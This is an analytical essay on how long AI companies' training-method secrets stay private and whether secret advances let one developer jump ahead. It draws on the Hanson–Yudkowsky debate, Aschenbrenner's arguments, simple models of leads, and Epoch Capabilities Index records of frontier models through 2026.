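The measured gap between open and closed models on private tests may be somewhat too large. To keep the questions confidential, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which slightly degrade the models' performance. Some of the tests are also not fully private, and the known lapses favour closed models. On both private and public tests, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

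Cloutier and colleagues were more optimistic about open models. They divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. That time fell from roughly a year and a half in the first era to 8.5 months for reasoning models. In the era of agents, which use tools and work through long tasks, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, though GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

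These results conflict less than they seem to. The times of five to six months agree with the other results from public benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues also measure only until an open model matches the model that began an era, and by then the closed companies have released better ones. Their own experience fits the private tests better. They still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 can score above it on their chosen benchmarks.

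### Why the gap is not the lifetime of a secret

A four-month lag depends on training compute as well as methods, so it doesn't show how far behind open developers' methods are. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows by 4.5x a year and their methods improve by 3x. Their effective compute then grows by about 2.4x in four months, so a follower four months behind has 2.4x less. If that follower trains with a tenth of the leader's compute, its methods must be about 4x more efficient than the leader's, including any gains from distillation.

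Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 and scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two points below GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8e24 FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6e25, about 11 times as much. If these estimates are right, Moonshot lagged in capability but got more from each unit of compute than OpenAI had in August 2025. But Epoch AI grades the GPT-5 estimate as speculative, a grade that allows for an error of up to 31x in either direction, and Moonshot may have benefited from the answers of closed models.

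In April 2026, Ho asked whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up through better efficiency. Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Ho saw little reason to expect such followers to innovate faster, since the leaders have more compute for experiments and can pay more for talent. Copying doesn't favour followers much either, because leaders also read followers' papers and hire their staff. Distillation does favour followers, but Ho guessed that it cuts the compute they need several-fold, which isn't enough to cover a tenfold gap. If that's right, followers would still lag by several months even if no methods were secret.

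The gap also depends on when and what companies choose to release. Besides GPT-4's 218-day wait, Cloutier and colleagues estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable. If a closed developer waits 114 days after training and an open one waits 30, the gap between their finished models is 84 days longer than the gap between their releases.

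The measured gap between the best closed model and the best open one can widen without any change in developers' methods. Alibaba has released most of its models as open weights but kept its best ones closed. If every developer did the same, the gap would grow even though each company knew only as much as before. The gap also doesn't measure whether one closed developer has a lead over the others.

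### Secrets in other industries and in cryptography

The AI cases look fairly ordinary beside those in other industries. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms about how quickly their competitors learned of new technology. Competitors generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information about how it worked within about a year of its development. Processes took longer to leak than products, but on average less than six months longer. Training methods are processes, but companies sell access to the resulting models, which gives competitors something to study.

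Mansfield relied on what firms believed about their competitors, and a firm might not know that a competitor had learned its secret, or might wrongly assume it had. His survey also concerns access to information, not the ability to use it. DeepSeek-V3's paper publicly described how DeepSeek had built the model, but a reader would still have needed the chips and a skilled team to reproduce it.

Some secrets in cryptography lasted much longer. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman independently published the general idea in 1976, six years after Ellis had it, and three researchers at MIT found essentially Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ kept its earlier work secret until 1997,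 27 years after Ellis's discovery.

While designing the cipher that became the American standard DES, IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way to break ciphers by studying how small changes in the input affect the output. They knew of it by 1974, strengthened DES against it and, after discussions with the National Security Agency, kept it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990 and noticed that DES resisted it surprisingly well. The design of DES had been public for over a decade by then, but outsiders had to rediscover the attack before they could see that DES was built to resist it.

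Few people knew these secrets, and few of them left to work for a competitor. Far fewer outsiders were looking for the same things than now work on language models. Frontier AI companies employ thousands of people who often change jobs, so most of their big secrets probably won't last 16 years. Still, IBM was an ordinary company, and it kept its secret even though anyone could inspect the resulting product.

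### The secrets missing from the list

Observed lifetimes of secrets are biased short because they exclude secrets that have not yet been exposed. Suppose AI companies made 20 important discoveries at the start of 2023, of which ten stay secret for six months and ten for six years. The average is three and a quarter years, but an observer in December 2026 would know of only the first ten and would conclude that AI secrets last six months. Someone compiling a history of cryptography in 1996 would have made the same error by leaving out GCHQ's discoveries, which were still secret.

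The secrets that have not come out probably also differ from those that have. OpenAI's three exposed secrets were all easy to summarise, and they concerned famous models that many people were trying to understand. A better mixture of training data, or the knowledge that some published idea fails in large runs, is not very newsworthy and leaves few traces in a product. It may also be harder for a departing employee to pass on. Such knowledge could stay private for years, and if several companies have found the same thing, each may wrongly believe that it is the only one.

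Estimating how long methods actually stay secret would require a list of the companies' discoveries, with the date of each, including those still secret. Standard statistical methods can account for the ones still secret, as they do for patients still alive at the end of a medical study. Only the companies could compile this list. They could publish the date of each discovery and whether it had since become public, without naming the method. However, even the companies may not know when a competitor found the same thing.

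## When secret advances would make one developer's progress uneven

How long a secret lasts limits the lead it can give. The lead also depends on how much a company discovers in that time, and on whether its discoveries come as many small gains or a few large ones. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008, when they debated on their shared blog whether a single AI project could race ahead of the rest of the world. They and their colleagues later turned the debate into a book. They were thinking of systems powerful enough to take over the world, but their disagreement about how innovation happens also applies to ordinary competition between companies.

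### Can one insight put a project far ahead?

Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain design, but only humans build nuclear plants. He infers that some small changes to a mind's design produce huge gains in ability. Nuclear reactions have a similar threshold. A reaction dies out if each fission sets off 0.999 further fissions on average, but keeps growing if each sets off 1.001.

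In an online discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky argued that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights may have far less than 95% of the finished system's ability. He said that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in how well computers played Go. If a company kept the twentieth insight secret, its competitors could know the other 19 and still be far behind.

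He made a different point about AlphaFold 2, whose parts had precedents around the field. In his view, only DeepMind knew how to combine them. Such a skill is probably harder to leak than an idea, but it didn't protect DeepMind for long. Within seven months, an academic team had closed most of the gap to AlphaFold 2's accuracy with RoseTTAFold.

Paul Christiano (2018), an AI safety researcher, had argued the opposite three years earlier in *Takeoff speeds*. He wrote that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build the worse version first. He uses "secret sauce" to mean a key insight without which developers can't reach some level of ability, however hard they try. (The MIT study of developers uses the term for any lasting advantage in efficiency.) Christiano thinks technologies have seldom depended on such insights, and that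 past AI applications have depended on them relatively little.

Christiano explains the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so they will add any valuable ability as early as they can, even in a weak form. He also argues that if a company could raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have made enormous profits six months earlier by spending half as much on a slightly weaker system.

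Yudkowsky replied that near misses often achieve very little. He knew of no cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and carried a tenth as many transactions. *Foom and Doom 1*, a later essay that defends the few-insights view, adds that smooth progress needs an explanation. Progress can stay smooth even if one ingredient easily yields large gains, because another may hold it back, but at least one bottleneck must be slow to remove. In today's AI industry, the supply of chips is an obvious candidate.

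Christiano's argument that someone builds a slightly worse version first is weaker against secret advances than against sudden ones, because that person may work at the same company. A developer can build a dozen intermediate versions in private and release only the last. Its progress would be gradual, but its competitors could still end up far behind.

### Hanson's case that innovation is mostly small

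In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, Hanson accepts that a team might jump far ahead if it found a large enough advance. He thinks this is unlikely, because research on innovation finds that most of its value comes from many small improvements. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he allows for occasional bigger advances, which is close to Amodei's description of many 1.2x multipliers and an occasional 10x.

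Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, which discarded all human knowledge of Go and then played better, as evidence that AI progress comes in large jumps. Hanson replied that one large jump, like one big earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how their sizes are distributed, and that two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson also proposed using citations to test whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy. Most fields have nearly the same distribution of citations once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If progress in machine learning were lumpier, he reasoned, its citations should be unusually concentrated on a few papers, and he expected that they weren't. He later raised the possibility that citations depend only on a paper's rank within its field, which would give every field the same distribution whatever the size of its advances,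 but he considered this unlikely.

The test can't detect unpublished advances, because nobody can cite them. If companies published their small improvements and kept the large ones secret, the citation record would look normal. Even normal lumpiness may be enough for one discovery to produce a large lead, because the lognormal curve that fits the citations gives a few papers a large share of the total.

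Hanson also argues that competitors share most innovations. A team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it, and the income pays for further work. A project that keeps everything to itself gives up that income and has to innovate faster than everyone else combined. AI companies have largely avoided this problem by selling access to a model while keeping the training method secret, so they lose little revenue. They still miss out on whatever outsiders would have added to a published method.

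Yudkowsky agrees that sharing matters. He points out that the most technologically advanced countries don't keep pulling further ahead of the rest, because knowledge crosses borders, whereas chimpanzees couldn't acquire the genes that made early humans smarter. Frontier companies seem much more like countries than like species, because they hire one another's researchers and read one another's papers.

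Even a large secret advance may give a lead in only one kind of work. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson distinguishes lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks. Eric Drexler addresses lumpy tasks in a report that imagines powerful AI as many narrow services, often from different firms. If the industry developed that way, a company with a tenfold secret gain in training models for mathematics might lead only in mathematics.

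### Aschenbrenner's 10x to 100x

In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a much larger effect from secrecy. He estimated that methods become about 3.2x (half an order of magnitude) more efficient each year, with further gains from changes that let models use more of their ability. He argued that open models were good because companies had published nearly everything until recently. Now that the leading companies had stopped, he expected "far more divergence ahead", with a few American companies holding an advantage worth 10x, 100x or more in compute.

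He contrasted this with American export controls on chips, which he guessed had raised Chinese companies' compute costs by about 3x. At the rate of progress he estimated, a one-year lead in methods would give a developer an advantage of about the same size.

Much of the case against his argument comes from his own essay, which describes thousands of people with access to the most important secrets, researchers who gossip at parties, and discoveries that one person could pass on in a short conversation. A competitor could also hire someone who knows the secrets.

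Aschenbrenner nevertheless thinks a company could protect its secrets, since perhaps only dozens of its staff need to know how a particular breakthrough works in detail, and the company could vet and monitor them. He points to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though their staff told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy their firm's advantage. The comparison is imperfect, because competitors can distil an AI company's models but can't buy access to a trading firm's strategies.

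He also admits that tighter security might slow research by about 10%. He thinks the slowdown is worth accepting for the United States as a whole, but that it could hurt a company whose American competitors didn't tighten their security too. A company may therefore choose to let more leak than he would like.

### How large a lead secrecy can sustain

A small model shows what these positions imply. Let G be the factor by which a company's methods improve in a year, s the share of that progress it keeps secret, measured on a logarithmic scale, and T the number of years before competitors acquire a secret. The company is then ahead by the secret progress of the last T years:

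ln(lead) = s × T × ln(G), which is the same as lead = G^(s × T)

The inputs below are illustrative, not measurements.

| Yearly gain (G) | Share secret (s) | Time to leak (T) | Lead | Months of progress in methods | Months if compute grows too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 50% | 9 months | 1.7x | 4.5 | 2 |
| 10x | 80% | 1 year | 6.3x | 9.6 | 6 |

In the first case, half of a 4x annual gain on a logarithmic scale is 2x a year, which compounds to 1.7x over nine months. A competitor whose methods also improve by 4x a year would need 4.5 months to make up the difference. The lead in months is s times T, so faster progress gives the company a larger multiplier but not a longer lead.

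Competitors also buy more chips, which lets them match the leader's present models sooner. The last column assumes that their compute grows by 4.5x a year, in line with the trend Lifland cites. Their effective compute then grows by 18x a year in the first case and 45x in the second, so they need only two months and six months, respectively, to catch up to those models.

At Aschenbrenner's rate of 3.2x a year, a 10x lead would take two years of entirely secret progress, and a 100x lead would take four. If half the progress leaked immediately, each lead would take twice as long. His forecast therefore depends on much faster progress or on secrets that last longer than GPT-4's architecture or o1's training method did. He did say the companies would have to protect their secrets much better.

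T should be the average lifetime of all secrets, including those that haven't been exposed. If the exposed secrets lasted six months on average but all secrets averaged a year, then with G at 4x and s at 50%, the lead would be 2x, not the 1.4x calculated from the exposed secrets alone.

The formula doesn't include the size of individual discoveries, so a company can build and keep a lead through small gains alone if enough of them stay secret for long enough. A lead is therefore not in itself evidence of lumpy progress.

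The formula compares the company with a follower that has no secrets of its own, but all frontier developers have some. If two of them are equally good at research and at keeping secrets, neither will be ahead on average. The lead at any moment then depends on luck, which matters much more when discoveries are large.

### How step size changes the picture

Suppose a developer's gains all have the same size, g, and arrive at random at a constant average rate. To average 4x a year on a logarithmic scale, the developer needs ln(4) / ln(g) gains a year. For random arrivals of this kind, the variance of the number of gains equals its average, so:

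standard deviation of a year's log gain = √(ln(4) × ln(g))

Raising e to this power turns it back into a factor. The sizes of the gains are again only illustrative.

| Size of each gain | Average number a year | Yearly spread (one standard deviation) | Years with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 7.6 | 1.65x | 0.05% |
| 2x | 2 | 2.7x | 14% |
| 10x | 0.6 | 6x | 55% |

If each advance brings a 1.2x gain, the developer improves by between 2.4x and 6.6x in most years. If each brings a 10x gain, the developer makes no progress in 55% of years, improves tenfold in 33%, and improves a hundredfold or more in 12%. An outsider could then easily mistake an average developer for a failing one or a runaway leader after seeing only a year or two of its work.

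A mix of large and small gains is more realistic. If half the developer's progress on a logarithmic scale comes from 10x gains and half from 1.2x gains, the yearly spread is 3.7x. The developer makes about 13 small discoveries for every large one, but the large ones account for 93% of the variance. A company can therefore progress very unevenly even if nearly all its discoveries are small.

Suppose two equally good competitors each improve by 4x a year and keep half their advances secret for nine months. If every advance is a 1.2x gain, the typical gap between them is about 1.5x. If every advance is a 10x gain, they are level about two-thirds of the time, and one leads by at least 10x the rest of the time. In both cases, the formula gives a company the same average secret advantage over a follower with no secrets, 1.7x (geometric average).

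### Why the field can look smooth anyway

Averaging the progress of several independent developers shrinks the spread. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation of the average falls with the square root of the number of developers. If five developers progress only through 10x gains, each has a yearly spread of 6x, but their average has a spread of 2.2x. The average of 13 such developers would be about as smooth as one developer's progress through 1.2x gains.

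The trend looks even smoother over longer periods. Over four years, the five developers' average annual rate would usually fall within a factor of 1.5 of the true 4x. Most outside estimates of algorithmic progress have wider ranges than that, so a smooth trend across the field can't rule out jumps by one company.

A smooth line of record scores is better evidence, because it tracks whichever developer is ahead and would show the leader's jump in full. But even a 10x gain could be hard to spot in that line. If methods improve by 4x a year and compute grows by 4.5x, the frontier gains another 10x in effective compute in under ten months anyway, so a discovery of that size could look like a model released somewhat early.

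### What keeps leads small

Developers' discoveries are related because they read the same papers, and a new generation of chips may make the same idea practical for all of them at once. If the yearly gains of the five developers have a correlation of 0.5 rather than 0, the spread of their average rises from 2.2x to 4x, while the spread of the difference between any two developers' yearly gains falls from 12.5x to 6x. Shared discoveries thus make the field's progress less even from year to year and the leads smaller.

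Large discoveries may also leak faster than small ones, as o1's training method probably did. If a developer finds a 10x gain 0.3 times a year on average, as in the mixed case, and each stays secret for only three months, it will have a 10x gain unknown to its competitors about 7% of the time. Its more durable advantage would come from small gains that nobody bothers to copy.

Secret gains may also overlap. Patel and Han's separate gains multiplied to 44x, but the joint gain was only about 15x. If the figure of 10x a year came from multiplying separate gains that overlapped to the same degree, the 6.3x lead in the second case would be 3.7x. An estimate based on the finished models' performance wouldn't need this correction, because it would already include the overlap. A competitor may also have a different solution to the same problem, in which case it would gain little from the secret one.

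A competitor with more chips can overcome a lead in methods. If a company has a 6.3x lead in methods but its competitor trains on ten times as many FLOP, the competitor has 1.6x more effective compute. Aschenbrenner himself worries that China could build much larger computing clusters than the United States, and so could win with methods that are only as good. But if the company with the secrets also has the most chips, as a rich frontier developer may, the two advantages multiply.

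### Many small gains released together

A developer whose research advances steadily can still appear to jump ahead when it releases a model. Suppose it finds 7.6 improvements a year, each a 1.2x efficiency gain, but releases a major model only every 18 months. Each release then combines 11 or 12 new gains, which make its methods 8x as efficient as the previous model's. If training compute also grows by 4.5x a year, the new model has about 76 times the effective compute of its predecessor.

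Now suppose a competitor always has exactly the same methods but releases a model every three months, so each release improves efficiency by only 1.4x over the last. Just before the first developer's next big release, that developer's public methods are nearly 18 months old, and outsiders will think it is between 5.7x and 8x behind. The day after the release, it will appear to have caught up or gone slightly ahead, even though the two companies were level throughout.

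Announcements can have the same effect. For example, Meta reported the result of nine months of rebuilding as a single gain of more than 10x.

How much a competitor gains from learning part of a secret depends on whether the jump came from one idea or many. If an 8x improvement comes from one idea, a single departing researcher could reveal all of it. If it comes from 11 or 12 separate changes, learning one of them gives a competitor only a 1.2x improvement. An apparent jump made of many small gains may therefore give a longer lead than a single breakthrough of the same size.

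Some combinations of changes do produce a real jump. A reader of Hanson's article gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, which depended on many improvements that individually left the maximum explosive yield at zero but together raised it to 22 kilotons. An AI method could behave the same way if, say, a new architecture only worked with a new optimiser and a new way of preparing data. The developer could find out by removing one change at a time and retraining the model. If each removal reduced the gain by a factor of about 1.2, the gains were separate. If removing any one change lost the whole 8x gain, the company had found something much closer to Yudkowsky's twentieth insight.

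## Whether individual developers have pulled ahead in jumps

Outsiders can't take a closed model apart this way, but they can look for jumps in its scores. If a secret method gave one developer a large, sudden advantage, that developer's next model should score well above the trend of earlier leading models, and competitors should take a while to catch up.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, suits this purpose best. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve that gives the expected score at every level of capability, then places each model where the curves best match its results. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a point is meant to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When the index began, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task that a model could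 complete with a 50% success rate.

### New leaders against the trend

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and the line rises by 14 points a year. The table compares each model's score with the line's value on its release date, and shows how long another company took to release a model that scored at least as well. The last two rows add GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, whose scores come from later Epoch AI publications. The table leaves out Claude Fable 5.1, which was already available when Astra came out and scored two points less than Astra.

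| Record-holder | Released | ECI | Points above or below trend | Matched by | Months until matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | Sep 2024 | 136.6 | −0.7 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | +1.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Mar 2025 | 144.6 | −0.4 | o3 | 0.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Apr 2025 | 147.1 | +1.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.1 |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | Jun 2025 | 147.5 | −0.3 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.3 |
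| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | −0.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | Oct 2025 | 150.3 | −2.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | −1.0 | GPT-5.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | +0.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | Feb 2026 | 156.2 | −0.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | Mar 2026 | 158.6 | +0.3 | Claude Fable 5 | 3.2 |
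| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | Apr 2026 | 161.7 | +1.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Jun 2026 | 162.5 | +0.5 | GPT-6 Astra | 2.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Sep 2026 | 166, later 169 | +0.7 or +3.7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Nov 2026 | 174 | +6.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.3 |

None of the first 13 models was more than 1.6 points above the line. That is partly because Epoch AI fitted the line to those same models, but a leader that had jumped far ahead would still stand out.

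The median time to parity was 3.2 months. Individual times are uncertain, because the 90% range on a recent model's score extends about three points either way. For example, Google took seven months to pass o3, but xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 in less than three months.

OpenAI held the top score on all but 39 of the 635 days between the releases of o1-mini and Fable 5. It kept its lead through a series of modest gains, a pattern that either many small unpublished advances or a larger budget would produce. Other companies also fell behind gradually. For example, Grok 4 was 0.6 points below the leader in July 2025, and Grok 4.6 was six points below by August 2026.

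Fable 5.2 is the only recent model that could count as a jump. It scored six points above the extended September trend, at the top of Epoch AI's 90% range for the next leader. But part of that gap may come from changes in the index itself. Lee gave Astra 166 points in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave it 169. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together whenever it adds results, so a model's score can change without the model being retested. If the same recalculation added three points to Fable 5.2's score, the model was only about three points above the trend. The change could also be specific to Astra, in which case Fable 5.2's score needs no correction.

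A rough conversion suggests how large an unpublished advance the index could reveal. If methods improve by 4x a year and training compute grows by 4.5x, then 14 points correspond to 18x more effective compute, and each point is worth about 1.2x. A sudden 10x gain would put a leading model about 11 points above the trend, and none of these models was that far above it. A 2x gain would add only three or four points, about as much as Astra's score changed between two publications. Fable 5.2's six points would be worth about 3.5x, or a little under 2x after the correction.

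### OpenAI's jump with o1

The trend line starts with o1-mini, so it doesn't show the clearest jump in the record, which came when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to earlier models and others without reasoning, and that line rises by only 6 points a year. In December 2024, o1 was 8.4 points above it, well outside the 90% range. That gap equals about 16 months of progress at the old pace.

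The best explanation for o1's score is OpenAI's unpublished training method, together with the extra compute o1 used while answering. A larger pretraining run doesn't explain the score, because GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out two months later, had no reasoning stage and scored five points lower.

Google matched o1 in 3.4 months, and other developers soon adopted reasoning too, so one company's jump led to faster progress across the industry. The timing of this acceleration is uncertain, however. Epoch AI had earlier dated it to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, so some of it may have had other causes.

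### Why single tests exaggerate jumps

OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in which a model has to explore an unfamiliar environment. OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% (Raschka, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*).

But Astra scored only 62.7% with the standard software that the test's operator, the ARC Prize Foundation, uses to connect models to the puzzles (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The 99.9% came from a run with a "Provider Adapter" (EconoTimes, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% ...*). MindStudio, a software company, says that the adapter preserves the model's reasoning between steps and that OpenAI's chart compared this result with those of older models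 tested under less favourable conditions. If Sol's score came from the standard software, the adapter accounts for about two-fifths of the 92-point difference.

A rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still large. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls it a real jump in frontier performance, and says Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

Such a rise can happen without an equally large jump in general capability. On some benchmarks, scores climb so steeply with capability that a small improvement takes a model from failing most questions to passing most of them. Lee puts Astra only four ECI points above Sol. If four points were enough to raise a score from 7.8% to 62.7% on the kind of curve Epoch AI fits, about eight points would raise it from 5% to 95%. The field gains eight points in less than seven months.

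Comparing a model only with its developer's previous one can also exaggerate its lead over competitors. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long command-line tasks, MindStudio reports scores of about 57.9% for OpenAI's Astra, 37.3% for its earlier model Sol, and 55.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Most of OpenAI's gain of about 21 points brought it level with Anthropic, and Astra leads Fable 5.1 by about 2 points.

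Merged indices disagree on whether Astra took the lead. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it level with Sol at 61 points on its Intelligence Index, five points below Fable 5.1, while the ECI put Astra two points above Fable 5.1. The ranking depends heavily on which subjects are tested. On Epoch AI's separate scales for mathematics and software engineering, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

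An advance can also save compute without raising scores much. On the Artificial Analysis coding index, Astra scored two points more than Sol but used a third as many tokens. Comparing only the scores would miss most of that improvement. Raschka adds that results from shared test software may understate how well a model works in the software its developer trained it for.

High index scores also don't guarantee that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

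A claim that one developer has jumped ahead is therefore much stronger if the jump appears on several merged indices and every model was tested the same way. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 may reflect an important new method for exploring unfamiliar environments, but it is not evidence that OpenAI's methods in general had become many times more efficient.

### The companies' own indices

Companies can score a model as soon as it is ready, so their internal records could show jumps that are harder to see when models are dated by release. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explanatory web page, Anthropic keeps its own version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly private. Few results connect it to the public data, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

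Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to its scores, one before a chosen date and one after. This method detects a lasting change of pace well but detects a single large discovery poorly, because such a discovery would raise the scores once without changing their slope.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) includes an "OpenAI ECI" among its measures of research output, along with lines of code changed and experiments run. An index limited to one company's models can show jumps by that company, but not whether competitors made the same gains at the same time.

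Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI now does some parts of the work. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

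In an interview that The News International reported on in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of the lab, instead called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. Both accounts may be true. He may have been thinking of newer models than Argon, or AI assistance may have kept progress on trend when it would otherwise have slowed. But a company has reasons to play down such a feedback loop in a safety report and to play it up in an interview.

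Argon also shows how a long gap between releases can make progress look like a breakthrough. It scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, 23 points more than Google's previous large model, and matched Astra less than a month after Astra's release. But that previous model was more than seven months old, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes, and one of Google's smaller Flash models had already gained 11 of the 23 points. Argon also used more than twice as many tokens per task as Astra.

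### Models that outsiders haven't seen

Release dates also don't show how long a company has had a model to itself. *Living One Model Ahead*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer Liberty (2026), quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex. Sottiaux wrote that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release, and that it had raised productivity enough to bring some plans forward by six months.

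OpenAI's staff may have had Astra for about six weeks by then. Willison (2026), a software developer, noticed that the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from roughly $160 in July to $600 by late August. He guessed that the rise began when staff got access to Astra. The dollar figures are based on public prices, and Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as Sol did, so switching the same number of tokens to Astra would have raised $160 to $400. The rise fits Willison's guess, but it doesn't mean researchers were getting nearly four times as much work from their agents.

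On 8 September, five days after releasing Astra, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It had used a next-generation model that it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra ten weeks later. If the two models were the same or closely related, OpenAI may have been near the level of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 two months before that model's release.

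Anthropic also uses its models before releasing them. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes pre-release work, including a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written in 30 hours and solutions to two open problems about black holes. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, a start-up used a non-public Anthropic model in early November to prove a long-open conjecture in quantum computing. That model may have been Fable 5.2, just before its release, or something stronger.

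At 14 ECI points a year, a six-week delay amounts to 1.6 points. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and Fable's release, which would amount to 4.4 points, almost as much as the five-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.2.

Liberty asks whether such private leads grow faster than the advances behind them spread, since each unreleased model can help build the next. The public record shows no sign of this between OpenAI and Anthropic. The models that set records from December 2025 to March 2026 went unmatched for three to four months, and those since then for less than three. However, if both companies have been holding back stronger models for longer, the release record wouldn't show it.

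### What could explain the steps of 2026

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the ECI for eight days. OpenAI couldn't have learned a method from Fable 5.2 and trained a model with it in that time, so it must already have had GPT-6.2 Astra nearly ready. Two companies moved about five points beyond Astra in the same two weeks. A shared cause, such as similar discoveries, more compute or changes in the index, explains this more easily than a secret only Anthropic had.

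Part of the gain may also come from compute used while answering. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, taking an average of 45 minutes per task and generating almost four times as many tokens as the median model. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second, at about 62, so Anthropic kept a small lead on this index.

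A much larger model seems less likely, though the evidence is indirect. Anthropic charges less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1 and says it generates text up to 30% faster, whereas a much larger model would normally be slower and more expensive to run. Anthropic's spending on compute grows by about 4x a year and OpenAI's by 3x, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At 4x a year, spending rises by only 1.3x in the 67 days between Astra and Fable 5.2, but a company can give one training run a larger share of its budget, so these growth rates don't rule out a much larger model. Kaplan said that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP, but Fable 5.2 may have been an exception.

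OpenAI changed both method and compute with Astra. The newsletter Latent Space calls it OpenAI's first "lightly looped" model and its first from Stargate, the company's data-centre project. OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which is too broad to identify which changes mattered. Astra's strength in mathematics and relative weakness in software would fit better training data or more practice in mathematics, since a general gain in efficiency should have helped with both. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without looping on the same data and compute, which would be needed to measure how much the looping contributed.

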